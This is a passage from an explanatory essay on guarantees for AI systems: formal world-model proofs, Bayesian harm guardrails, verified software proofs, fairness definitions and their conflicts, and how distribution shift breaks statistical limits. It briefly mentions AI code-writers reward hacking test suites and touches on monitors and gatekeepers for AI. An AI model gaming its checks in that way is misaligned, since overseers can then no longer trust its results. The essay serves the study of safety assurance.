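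The world model can be incomplete, but it has to cover the effects that matter to the specification. Where the facts are uncertain, it should, if feasible, over-approximate them by allowing for more than can really happen. For example, a model of the car could let b take any value from 4 to 6 and require safety for all of them. The car would then start braking earlier, and the proof would also hold on the wet road.

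Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argues that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about AI systems in the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what one proposal needs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

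Dickson also says that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe, a researcher who now works on a British programme in this field, replies that this is unfair, because a specification can set a probability of harm and the verifier can provide something weaker than a formal proof. This answers the charge of promising perfection, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong, because even a proof that harm happens at most once in a million runs applies only to runs of the model.

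Over-approximation is a better reply. It works well when a few measured ranges capture the uncertainty, as they do for brakes, but it is much harder to apply to people. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the model allows a person to react to a message in any way, no message is provably harmless. Ruling out some reactions requires a justification, and psychology has no laws strong enough to provide one.

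The defenders respond by proposing that people not deal with such systems directly. Instead of chatting with users, a very capable AI would produce something a verifier can check, such as a control policy for a power grid. The same reader asked what share of economically valuable work this arrangement could cover. That share matters a great deal because companies already sell general-purpose assistants that talk directly with the public on any subject.

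Advocates also plan to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when observations contradict the world model. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and monitoring checks the model against observations. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the idea but went too far in thinking it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The alarm can still come too late to save the boat, for example if a sensor spots the fallen tree only when the boat is already at C3.

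### Bounding harm across many models

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to work with many world models, or theories about the world, at once. Their system gives each theory a prior probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Before the agent acts, a guardrail checks every theory that is still plausible and blocks the action if any of them predicts too much harm.

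| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.01% |
| Second | 9.9% | 1% |
| Third | 0.1% | 50% |

Averaged over the theories, the chance of harm is only about 0.16 per cent, but if the third theory is true, the action causes harm half the time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives. This is because the chance that the data ever favour the weighted mix of all the theories over the true one by a factor of 20 is at most one in 20. The guardrail can use this limit to decide which theories are still plausible. If δ is 0.05 and the true theory had a prior of at least 1 per cent, the guardrail has to keep every theory with a probability of at least 0.05 per cent. That includes the third theory, so the bound on harm is 50 per cent and the guardrail blocks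 the action.

This result holds even when the data points aren't independent, so it suits an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. However, the true theory must be on the list, and a long list can make the agent useless because it will nearly always contain some surviving theory that predicts disaster.

A less cautious rule uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In the table this is the second theory, so the bound would be 1 per cent. If the third theory were true, that bound would be badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that the rule becomes valid with enough independent data, but a user can't tell when there is enough. And no one can compute these probabilities exactly for a realistic list of theories, so a working guardrail would depend on approximations.

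### From power grids to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on guaranteed safety through the £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Martinez Suñe now works on. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its success was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

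In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, reports in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme moved £18 million from the competition to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

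ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the agency dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress. The changes also move the work to software, where the critics' objections are weakest because a program, unlike a cell or a person, has a complete set of symbolic rules. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

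### What 239 software proofs cover

The most visible advances in proofs in 2026 were also in software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs of just 16 bytes.

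Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about compiled programs and wrote proofs of them, which the proof checker Rocq verified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Each proof covers one of 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, and shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, other entry points or other kinds of error.

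| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 chosen entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Exiting normally | Wrong results that trigger no check |
| Programs with a single thread | Faults that appear when threads interact |
| A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | Other processors, and mistakes in the model |
| A fixed amount of memory | Behaviour with a different amount |

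The limit on input size can leave real bugs outside a proof. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one of the bugs found during the work was in an image decoder and needed an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger it. With a limit of 1 megabyte, Claude could have proved a true statement about that decoder and left the bug in place. Claude also fixed some of the bugs before completing its proofs, so anyone still running the old version of one of those libraries has no guarantee.

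Dalrymple argues that when an AI system writes the code, a proof checker is much harder to fool by reward hacking than a set of tests, because the program has to be right in every case, not only in the cases tested. The statement being proved can still leave something out. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, that someone has to write down how the software should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything. For example, a proof that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original does not cover a malicious file that the compressor never made.

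### When the model comes from data

The proofs about software start from known instructions, but engineers have to measure a car's brakes, and any error in the measurements carries over into their proof.

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, puts a number on that error. The engineers draw N independent samples of whatever is uncertain and choose the best design that is safe in all of them. If the problem is convex and the design has d adjustable numbers, then the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a share ε of new cases is at most

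Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Suppose the engineers measure 299 stops and set b to the weakest braking they saw. They have chosen one number, b, so d is 1 and the formula becomes (1 − ε)^N, as in the earlier test with 299 harmless answers. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that the brakes will be weaker than b in at most 1 per cent of future stops.

Here too, the 95 per cent concerns which sample happened to be drawn, and the 1 per cent concerns new cases. The barrier function still proves that the car never hits the wall if its brakes achieve b. But if the brakes fall short of b in 1 per cent of stops, a car that makes one stop a day has about a 97 per cent chance of at least one stop a year that the proof does not cover. Most of those stops would probably still end safely, because a car is rarely at the edge of its safety margin.

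| Stops measured | Adjustable numbers | Largest share of uncovered stops | Chance that the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,375 | 1 | 1% | One in a million |
| 2,995 | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| About 1,570 | 10 | 1% | 5% |

Measuring fewer than five times as many stops is enough to reduce the chance of a wrong claim from one in 20 to one in a million. Reducing the share of uncovered stops takes many more measurements, as it did for rare harms, and reducing it to zero would take infinitely many. Sampling alone therefore can't support a guarantee for every run.

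Assuming smoothness can extend a guarantee from a finite set of measurements to every run. Samari and colleagues describe guarantees based on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a quantity can change between nearby states. If L is 2 and every measured state has a safety margin of at least 0.1, then every state within 0.05 of a measured one is also safe. Measurements spaced closely enough therefore cover all the states between them, and the guarantee is not probabilistic. But the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, and engineers have to know L. If they estimate it from the same data, the guarantee is uncertain again.

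Many newer systems learn the whole world model, usually as a neural network that predicts what follows each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that high accuracy alone does not make such a model safe to plan with. The map that omits the fallen tree is right about 24 of the river's 25 cells. Its only error is at D4, where the shield sends every boat that starts at A1.

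*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn two linked models, a predictive one and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. The agent would measure how far the two differ and correct them as it gains experience. Earlier work has achieved parts of this, including learned models with a measurable error, but the combined system is still a proposal. An agent that corrects its models through experience may also have to encounter a hazard before it can add that hazard to them.

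## Fairness constraints and what they leave unprotected

Unfairness is seldom visible in a single decision, so a proof about every run does little to prevent it. Developers therefore constrain averages over groups, and they can choose among several averages to constrain.

### Five definitions

Suppose a lender decides on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and that someone knows which of them would repay.

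| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, turned down | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, turned down | 400 | 760 |

The share of a group who would repay, called the base rate, is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Four common definitions of fairness each require some share to be the same in both groups.

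| Definition | Share that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approved, among all applicants | 50% | 20% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The same, and also approved among those who would default | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
| Predictive parity | Would repay, among those approved | 80% | 80% | Yes |

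A lender's false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves, and its false negative rate is the share of good borrowers it turns down. Predictive parity compares precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, across groups.

Demographic parity is stricter than the related four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes two known flaws in demographic parity. The lender could satisfy it by approving the 350 best applicants in A and 350 people at random in B, only about 70 of whom would repay. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would violate it by approving the 500 people in A and 200 in B who would repay.

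Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares people instead of groups and requires similar people to receive similar decisions. The counts above are not enough to check it, because it also needs a measure of how similar two applicants are. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the need for such assumptions as the main drawback of individual fairness. Individual fairness can also conflict with the group definitions. For example, a lender might achieve demographic parity by requiring a credit score of 600 in one group and 650 in the other, but two applicants from different groups who both score 620 would then receive different decisions.

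### Why the definitions conflict

The lender satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity but not equalised odds, and this is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its precision, and FNR and FPR its false negative and false positive rates. The lender approves a share p(1 − FNR) of the group who would repay. For each of them, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would default. Dividing the approved defaulters by all the defaulters, a share 1 − p of the group, gives

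FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for the group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.25 for the group with a base rate of 0.2, so their false positive rates must be 0.20 and 0.05. If the lender instead made both error rates 0.2 in each group, it would approve 160 good borrowers and 160 defaulters in B, and precision there would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

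Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct, and in the data 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, those base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate was in fact lower for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

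Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose the lender gives each applicant a probability of repaying. The scores are calibrated if, in each group, 70 per cent of the people with a score of 70 per cent repay, and likewise for every other score. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Suppose also that good borrowers have the same average score y in both groups, and defaulters the same average score x. Then

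0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 and 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem's only other exception is equal base rates. For yes-or-no decisions, the identity allows something slightly weaker than perfect prediction. For example, a lender that never approves a defaulter has a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it turns down many good borrowers.

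Developers may try to create the exception by resampling their training data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures, but an absolute disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they measured it with data from an audit study.

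*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If two groups' data differ at all, the model can pass every criterion on the list and still fail another. But a criterion can compare the groups' averages on any function of their data, including one that has no bearing on the decision, so the remaining difference need not harm anyone.

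### What approximate fairness allows

The conflicts above arise from requiring exact equality between groups, which few users need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed error rates and precision to differ slightly between groups and counted the possible combinations. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

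If the lender's base rates were 50 and 40 per cent, for example, precisions of 81 and 79 per cent would bring the false positive rates within 5 points of each other. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, a tolerance of 5 points is not enough at this level of accuracy. Even if precision is 82.5 per cent in A and 77.5 per cent in B, and the false negative rates are 22.5 and 17.5 per cent, the false positive rates are still about 16 and 6 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness always requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The first example suggests that, with a 5-point tolerance, base rates 10 points apart can count as approximately equal.

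Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people whom a decision-maker could select while meeting all three constraints. When base rates were close, such a group usually existed however many people the decision-maker had to select. In a diabetes dataset, where 90 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men had the condition, one existed only if the decision-maker selected 5 to 10 per cent of patients. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27 per cent in rural areas and 9 per cent in cities, they found none. Because the search used everyone's true outcome, it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that an algorithm could find it from the information available beforehand.

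### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, the basis of Fairlearn, enforces many of these definitions by turning each into a series of ordinary classification problems. For example, a lender that assigns a penalty of 1 to both kinds of mistake approves anyone with more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. If group A has a higher approval rate than group B, the algorithm can move towards demographic parity by adding 0.1 to the penalty for approving someone in A and subtracting 0.1 in B. A classifier that knows each person's group will then require a 55 per cent chance of repaying in A and 45 per cent in B, which brings the approval rates closer together.

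The algorithm searches for the right adjustment by training a classifier, measuring the remaining gap, changing the costs and training again. These costs act as the multipliers of a constrained problem, and as with the robot that guarded two areas, the last solution may not satisfy the constraint even when the average over all rounds does. The method therefore keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants can get different answers, so Agarwal and colleagues also offer a search for a single classifier, which may be less accurate or slightly violate the constraint.

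The method cannot enforce predictive parity because it requires fixed sets of people to compare, such as everyone in B who would repay. Predictive parity compares the people the classifier approves, and that set changes with the classifier.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting classifier is nearly as accurate on new data as the best classifier that satisfies the constraint, and its gap exceeds the limit by only a small amount. For most kinds of classifier, this amount shrinks with the square root of the number of people in each group, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. The proof leaves constants unspecified, so a user can't use it to show that the gap is below 0.05. The method also loosens the limit slightly on the training data so that an unlucky sample does not exclude the best fair classifier. A Seldonian algorithm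 instead prioritizes staying within the limit and adds a safety margin, which helps explain why Fairlearn broke limits that Seldonian algorithms kept in the grade-prediction experiments.

The reductions method generally matched or beat three alternatives on four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Almost all the methods greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data on occupations.

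### Subgroups inside equal groups

Satisfying a fairness constraint for each race and each gender does not protect every combination of them. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. A classifier that approves only Black men and white women, and approves all of them, has the same 50% approval rate for each race and each gender, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

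Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally. They found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in a later study by the same group, common fairness algorithms often satisfied constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

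Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes difficult, since 18 yes-or-no attributes divide people into 262,144 subgroups. The main obstacle is finding the worst-treated subgroup among so many. Getting enough data is less of a problem, because the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as finding the rule that best fits noisy data, a standard learning problem. No known fast method always solves that problem, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on it in practice.

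Their remedy uses such an algorithm as an auditor, which searches for the subgroup with the worst violation. A learner then adjusts the classifier, and the two repeat these steps until neither can do much better. On data about crime in US communities, the method produced useful classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all subgroups that a linear rule on 18 attributes could define.

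The definition can't protect every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier misjudges are themselves a subgroup, and only a perfect classifier would treat them well. It also multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. If the limit on that product is 0.01, a lender could refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of applicants. Dividing people more finely also makes it harder to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. Bell and colleagues point out that base rates differ at least as much between combinations of race and sex as between races or sexes alone, and usually more.

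### Equality by making one group worse off

A lender can equalise two approval rates by raising the lower one or cutting the higher one. In the opening example, cutting A's approvals from 500 to 200 achieves demographic parity, although 300 fewer people get loans and nobody in B gains. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can also happen when error rates are equalised. Suppose the best available classifier finds 90 per cent of tumours in one group of patients and 80 per cent in another, and nobody can improve on the 80. Exact equality would mean missing ten more tumours in every hundred in the first group.

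A profit-seeking lender will choose whichever adjustment costs it less. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses a bank that maximises profit under a fairness rule. Suppose that such a bank earns 1 unit from each repayment and loses 4 on each default, and that a repayment raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points while a default lowers it by 100.

| Chance of repaying | Protected group, per 100 | Other group, per 100 | Average profit per loan | Average change in borrower's score |
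|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 70 | +0.5 | +35 |
| 70% | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | +5 |
| 40% | 60 | 30 | −2 | −40 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank approves only people with a 90 per cent chance of repaying, who make up 20 per cent of the protected group and 70 per cent of the other group. Demographic parity requires it to approve both groups at the same rate. Raising that rate above 20 per cent earns the bank half a unit on each extra loan in the other group and loses it half a unit on each extra loan in the protected group. If the protected group makes up more than half of all applicants, the bank therefore stops at 20 per cent. The other group then receives 50 fewer loans per 100 applicants, and the protected group receives the same number as before.

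One response is to aim to improve the worse-off group's position instead of making the groups equal, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares the two goals in a model of lending. An egalitarian measure, based on the difference between the groups, may lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate. A Rawlsian measure, based only on the worse-off group's losses, never lowers any group's rate but may leave a gap.

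The levelling-down objection is also weaker when the good is scarce. If an employer has ten vacancies to fill, hiring fewer people from the advantaged group means hiring more from the other, so the advantaged group's loss benefits someone else.

### Harm that appears later

Being approved for a loan can harm the borrower. In the bank's table, a loan to someone with a 40 per cent chance of repaying lowers that person's credit score by 40 points on average. Liu and colleagues call a policy actively harmful if it lowers a group's average score. They prove that a bank without a fairness rule never does this, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. The bank here meets that condition because it needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment to break even, while the borrower's expected score neither rises nor falls at 67 per cent.

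A fairness rule can push the bank past both points. The table shows the protected group's average change in score, counting a change of zero for members who get no loan.

| Protected group's share of applicants | Approval rate under demographic parity | Average change in protected group's score |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule, any share | 20% | +7 |
| Over 50% | 20% | +7 |
| 20% to 50% | 40% | +8 |
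| Under 20% | 70% | −4 |

When the protected group is small, lending to it at a loss costs the bank less than turning away good customers in the other group. The bank therefore applies the other group's usual approval rate of 70 per cent to everyone. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the protected group is a small enough share of applicants and the other group's usual approval rate is high enough that it would lower the protected group's scores if applied to it.

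Equal opportunity may do better or worse than demographic parity. If the protected group makes up 15 per cent of applicants, equal opportunity leads this bank to approve 40 per cent of the group, and the group's average score rises by 8 points. Under demographic parity it falls by 4. If the group's share is 10 per cent, the bank approves 78 per cent of the group under equal opportunity, and the average score falls by 7. Liu and colleagues found no general rule about which definition is safer. They also show that equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the protected group than it would have without any rule. This can happen when scores vary widely within the group, so that the bank already approves most of its good borrowers but few of its members overall.

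These results depend on a simple model with one round of lending, in which being refused a loan has no average effect on a person's score. Liu and colleagues' experiments on real credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but the researchers had to assume how the scores would respond to loans. They also offer a partial defence of fairness rules. If a bank underestimates how reliably the protected group repays, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help.

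They also suggest dropping the comparison between groups and instead maximising the protected group's average score, while limiting the bank's lost profit. In the example, the bank would approve everyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying, at a cost of 10 units per 100 protected applicants. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect people, which few lenders have.

Valdrighi and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a fairer policy is also better for the lender. A loan at the lender's break-even point costs it nothing on average but raises the borrower's score by 20 points, so the lender may have a better customer next time. They prove that if accepting such people leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them, a policy that puts too little weight on Rawlsian fairness can be improved on. Some fairer policy, once in use, is at least as good for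 both the lender and the borrowers and better for one of them. On US credit-score data, small fairness weights were too small in this sense when the lender's losses came only from the loans it made.

However, a lender's gain does not prove that borrowers gained. If the lender is judged on accuracy, its results can improve when applicants become less creditworthy, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

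### Constraining the later effect itself

Weber and colleagues' ELF, the Seldonian algorithm described earlier, constrains the later outcome without a model of how decisions cause it. Since a bank's records contain only outcomes that followed its old classifier's decisions, ELF reweights those outcomes by importance sampling to estimate outcomes under a new one. Each person receives only one decision, so the likelihood ratios do not multiply as they do in long tasks. ELF then applies the usual held-out test to the reweighted outcomes.

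The bank must have recorded each person's details, group, decision and later outcome, along with the probability the old classifier assigned to that decision. The old classifier must also have had some chance of making any decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues note that many classifiers assign some probability to every answer, but this helps only if the bank samples its decisions at random according to those probabilities. A bank that always refuses people below a fixed score has no record of how they would have fared with a loan.

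Over the 500 trials of the foster-care experiment, ELF never left either group worse off than before. Fairlearn and the other methods that enforced ordinary definitions of fairness always left Black people worse off, and often White people too. With 1,000 records, ELF's classifiers were 83 per cent accurate and the others over 90 per cent, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

Weber and colleagues computed the simulated later outcome as a weighted sum of the classifier's prediction and random noise, so a positive prediction always helped. Keeping a group's average outcome from falling therefore meant giving that group at least as many positive predictions as before. This setup is a good test of whether ELF prevents levelling down, and it helps explain why methods that only compare groups did so badly. But it doesn't test the case that worried Liu and colleagues, in which approving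 more people harms them.

ELF also cannot use a record until the outcome it constrains has been observed. If the bank measures savings two years after a loan, its newest usable records are two years old, and the guarantee holds only if loans still affect people as they did then.

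## When deployment differs from the data

Most statistical guarantees, including ELF's, assume that deployment cases come from the same population as the data. HC-RLHF, for example, assumes this about prompts. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which certifies ways of using extra computation on a model's answers, states that after a shift the guarantee applies to the old population and not to the new one.

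Any difference between the two populations is a distribution shift, and a small one can be enough to break a limit. Suppose a model answers two kinds of question. Easy questions make up 90 per cent of the test data and get a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time. Hard questions make up the other 10 per cent and get a harmful answer 30 per cent of the time. The overall rate of harm is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

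so with enough data the model passes a test with a limit of 5 per cent. After release, users ask more hard questions, which now make up 30 per cent of the total:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%

The model treats every question exactly as before, but the rate of harm is now more than twice the limit. The rate passes the 5 per cent limit once hard questions exceed about 10.7 per cent of the total. More test data would only have given a more precise measurement of the earlier 4.8 per cent. A smaller δ would not have helped either, because δ limits the chance of an unlucky sample from the old population.

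### Four kinds of change

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) classifies shifts by which part of the population changes and which stays the same. Different guarantees hold under each kind of shift.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions (demographic shift) | Inputs and outcomes within each group | More women apply | Limits on the gap between those groups |
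| Inputs (covariate shift) | The chance of each outcome for a given input | Incomes fall across a region | Limits that hold for every single input |
| Base rates (label shift) | The inputs of people with a given outcome | A disease spreads | Equalised odds and equal opportunity |
| The relation of inputs to outcomes (concept shift) | The inputs, in the simplest case | A disease becomes resistant to a drug | Demographic parity |

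Demographic parity still holds after the last kind of change because it depends only on approval rates, which are determined by the inputs. A lender could keep approving both groups at the same rate even as many more borrowers in one group default.

The first row also needs a qualification. A gap between men and women doesn't depend on how many of each apply, but it can depend on other proportions, such as the share of each sex who are under 40. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of men whatever their age, 40 per cent of women under 40 and 60 per cent of older women. If half the applicants of each sex are under 40, men and women have equal approval rates. If 80 per cent of each sex are under 40, the rate for women falls to 44 per cent while the rate for men stays at 50 per cent.

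A proof about every run doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so a shift can undermine it only by producing something the proof's model leaves out. A quantilizer's limit on harm also holds when the mix of situations changes, because it applies to each situation separately. The quantilizer still does at most 1/q times as much harm as the baseline, although the baseline itself may do more harm in the new mix.

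Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts combine several of these kinds, so a guarantee that survives one of them may still fail.

### When base rates change

The third row of the table comes from a theorem in Asiaee and Aryan's *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026). Suppose that in both groups, a lender approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. At first, half of each group would repay, but then the share in group B falls to 30 per cent.

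| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approved, among all applicants | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Would repay, among those approved | 80% | 80% | 63% |

The lender satisfied every group definition before the change. Afterwards it satisfies only equalised odds and equal opportunity. If p is the base rate, the approval rate is

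0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

so each fall of 10 points in the base rate lowers approvals by 6 points. The 0.6 is the difference between the two approval rates in the middle of the table, which measures how well the lender tells good borrowers from bad ones. A more discerning lender would therefore drift further from demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a change in base rates only if it is no better than chance, or if the groups' base rates change in one particular ratio. For this lender, both would have to move by the same number of points.

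The theorem assumes that within each group, both the people who would repay and those who would default look the same to the lender as before. This is plausible for a disease that spreads without changing its symptoms. It is doubtful for credit risk, which Asiaee and Aryan also list as a suitable case. If a factory closes, many of the new defaulters will have the same good credit histories as people who repay. The lender will approve more than 20 per cent of the defaulters in B, and equalised odds will fail as well.

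Where the assumption does hold, the lender can restore demographic parity without waiting to see who defaults. It observes that it now approves 38 per cent of group B, and solves 0.2 + 0.6p = 0.38 to find that p is 30 per cent. It then corrects its predictions, so that an applicant in B whose predicted chance of repaying would once have been 70 per cent now gets 50 per cent. It then picks a cut-off for each group that makes the approval rates equal. The lender must know each new applicant's group to do this.

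Asiaee and Aryan tested such a method on census income data, resampled so that the groups had base rates of 15 and 40 per cent. The correction cut the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 19 points to about 1, and lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 82.1 per cent. On simulated data, equalising these rates raised the gap in equalised odds from about 3 points to 15, as the conflict between the definitions would suggest. Asiaee and Aryan built the shifted data to satisfy their own assumption, so the results show that the method works when the assumption is true, but not how often real changes satisfy it.

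### Reweighting to a known mix

If the developer of the question-answering model knows that hard questions will make up 30 per cent of the total in deployment, the developer can still use the old test data by reweighting it. Each hard question counts three times, because the share of hard questions rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Each easy question counts 7/9 times, because the share of easy questions falls from 90 to 70 per cent. The reweighted rate of harm is 10.4 per cent, so the model fails the test before it is deployed.

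Reweighting makes the test less precise, because more of the result now depends on the few hard questions. By the rule of thumb given earlier for importance sampling, 1,000 reweighted questions give about as precise an estimate as 690 drawn from the new mix. The method also assumes that only the proportions change. If the new hard questions are harder than the old ones, the estimate will be too low.

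Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, built a family of algorithms called Shifty on the assumption that only the group proportions change. The user supplies the new proportions, or intervals for them, and Shifty looks for a model that will, with high confidence, meet the fairness constraints in the new population. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original code in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They found that the fairness guarantee held, but could not confirm the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data.

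A loss may occur because Shifty chooses among models trained on the old data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that corrects the data and then trains a new model on it. The retrained models were fairer and at least about as accurate, even though Shifty received the exact test distribution. However, the comparison reports average unfairness, whereas Shifty is designed to limit the probability that unfairness exceeds a chosen amount.

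When a system may decline to answer, correcting for a shift can reduce the number of requests it answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when a certified rule permits it. In one dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, requests outside the assistant's scope made up about 6 per cent of the evaluation data but 18 per cent of the official test data. When the share rose to 30 per cent, only 75 per cent of the answers the old rule allowed were right. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated proportions, it answered more requests but made more mistakes.

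### Preparing for a range

Often nobody knows the new mix in advance. If the developer knows only that between 10 and 30 per cent of questions will be hard, they need only check the two ends of that range, because the rate of harm rises in a straight line between them. To stay within 5 per cent throughout, the model could give harmful answers to at most 12 per cent of hard questions, instead of 30. If the mix could be anything, the limit would be 5 per cent for each kind of question.

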